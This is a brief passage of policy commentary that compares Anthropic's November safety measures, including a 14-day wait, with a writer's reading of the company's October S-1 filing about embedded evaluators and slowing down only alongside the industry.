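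The October filing is a more recent baseline for judging the November measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi took the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. On that reading, the 14-day wait went slightly further than Anthropic had told investors to expect.
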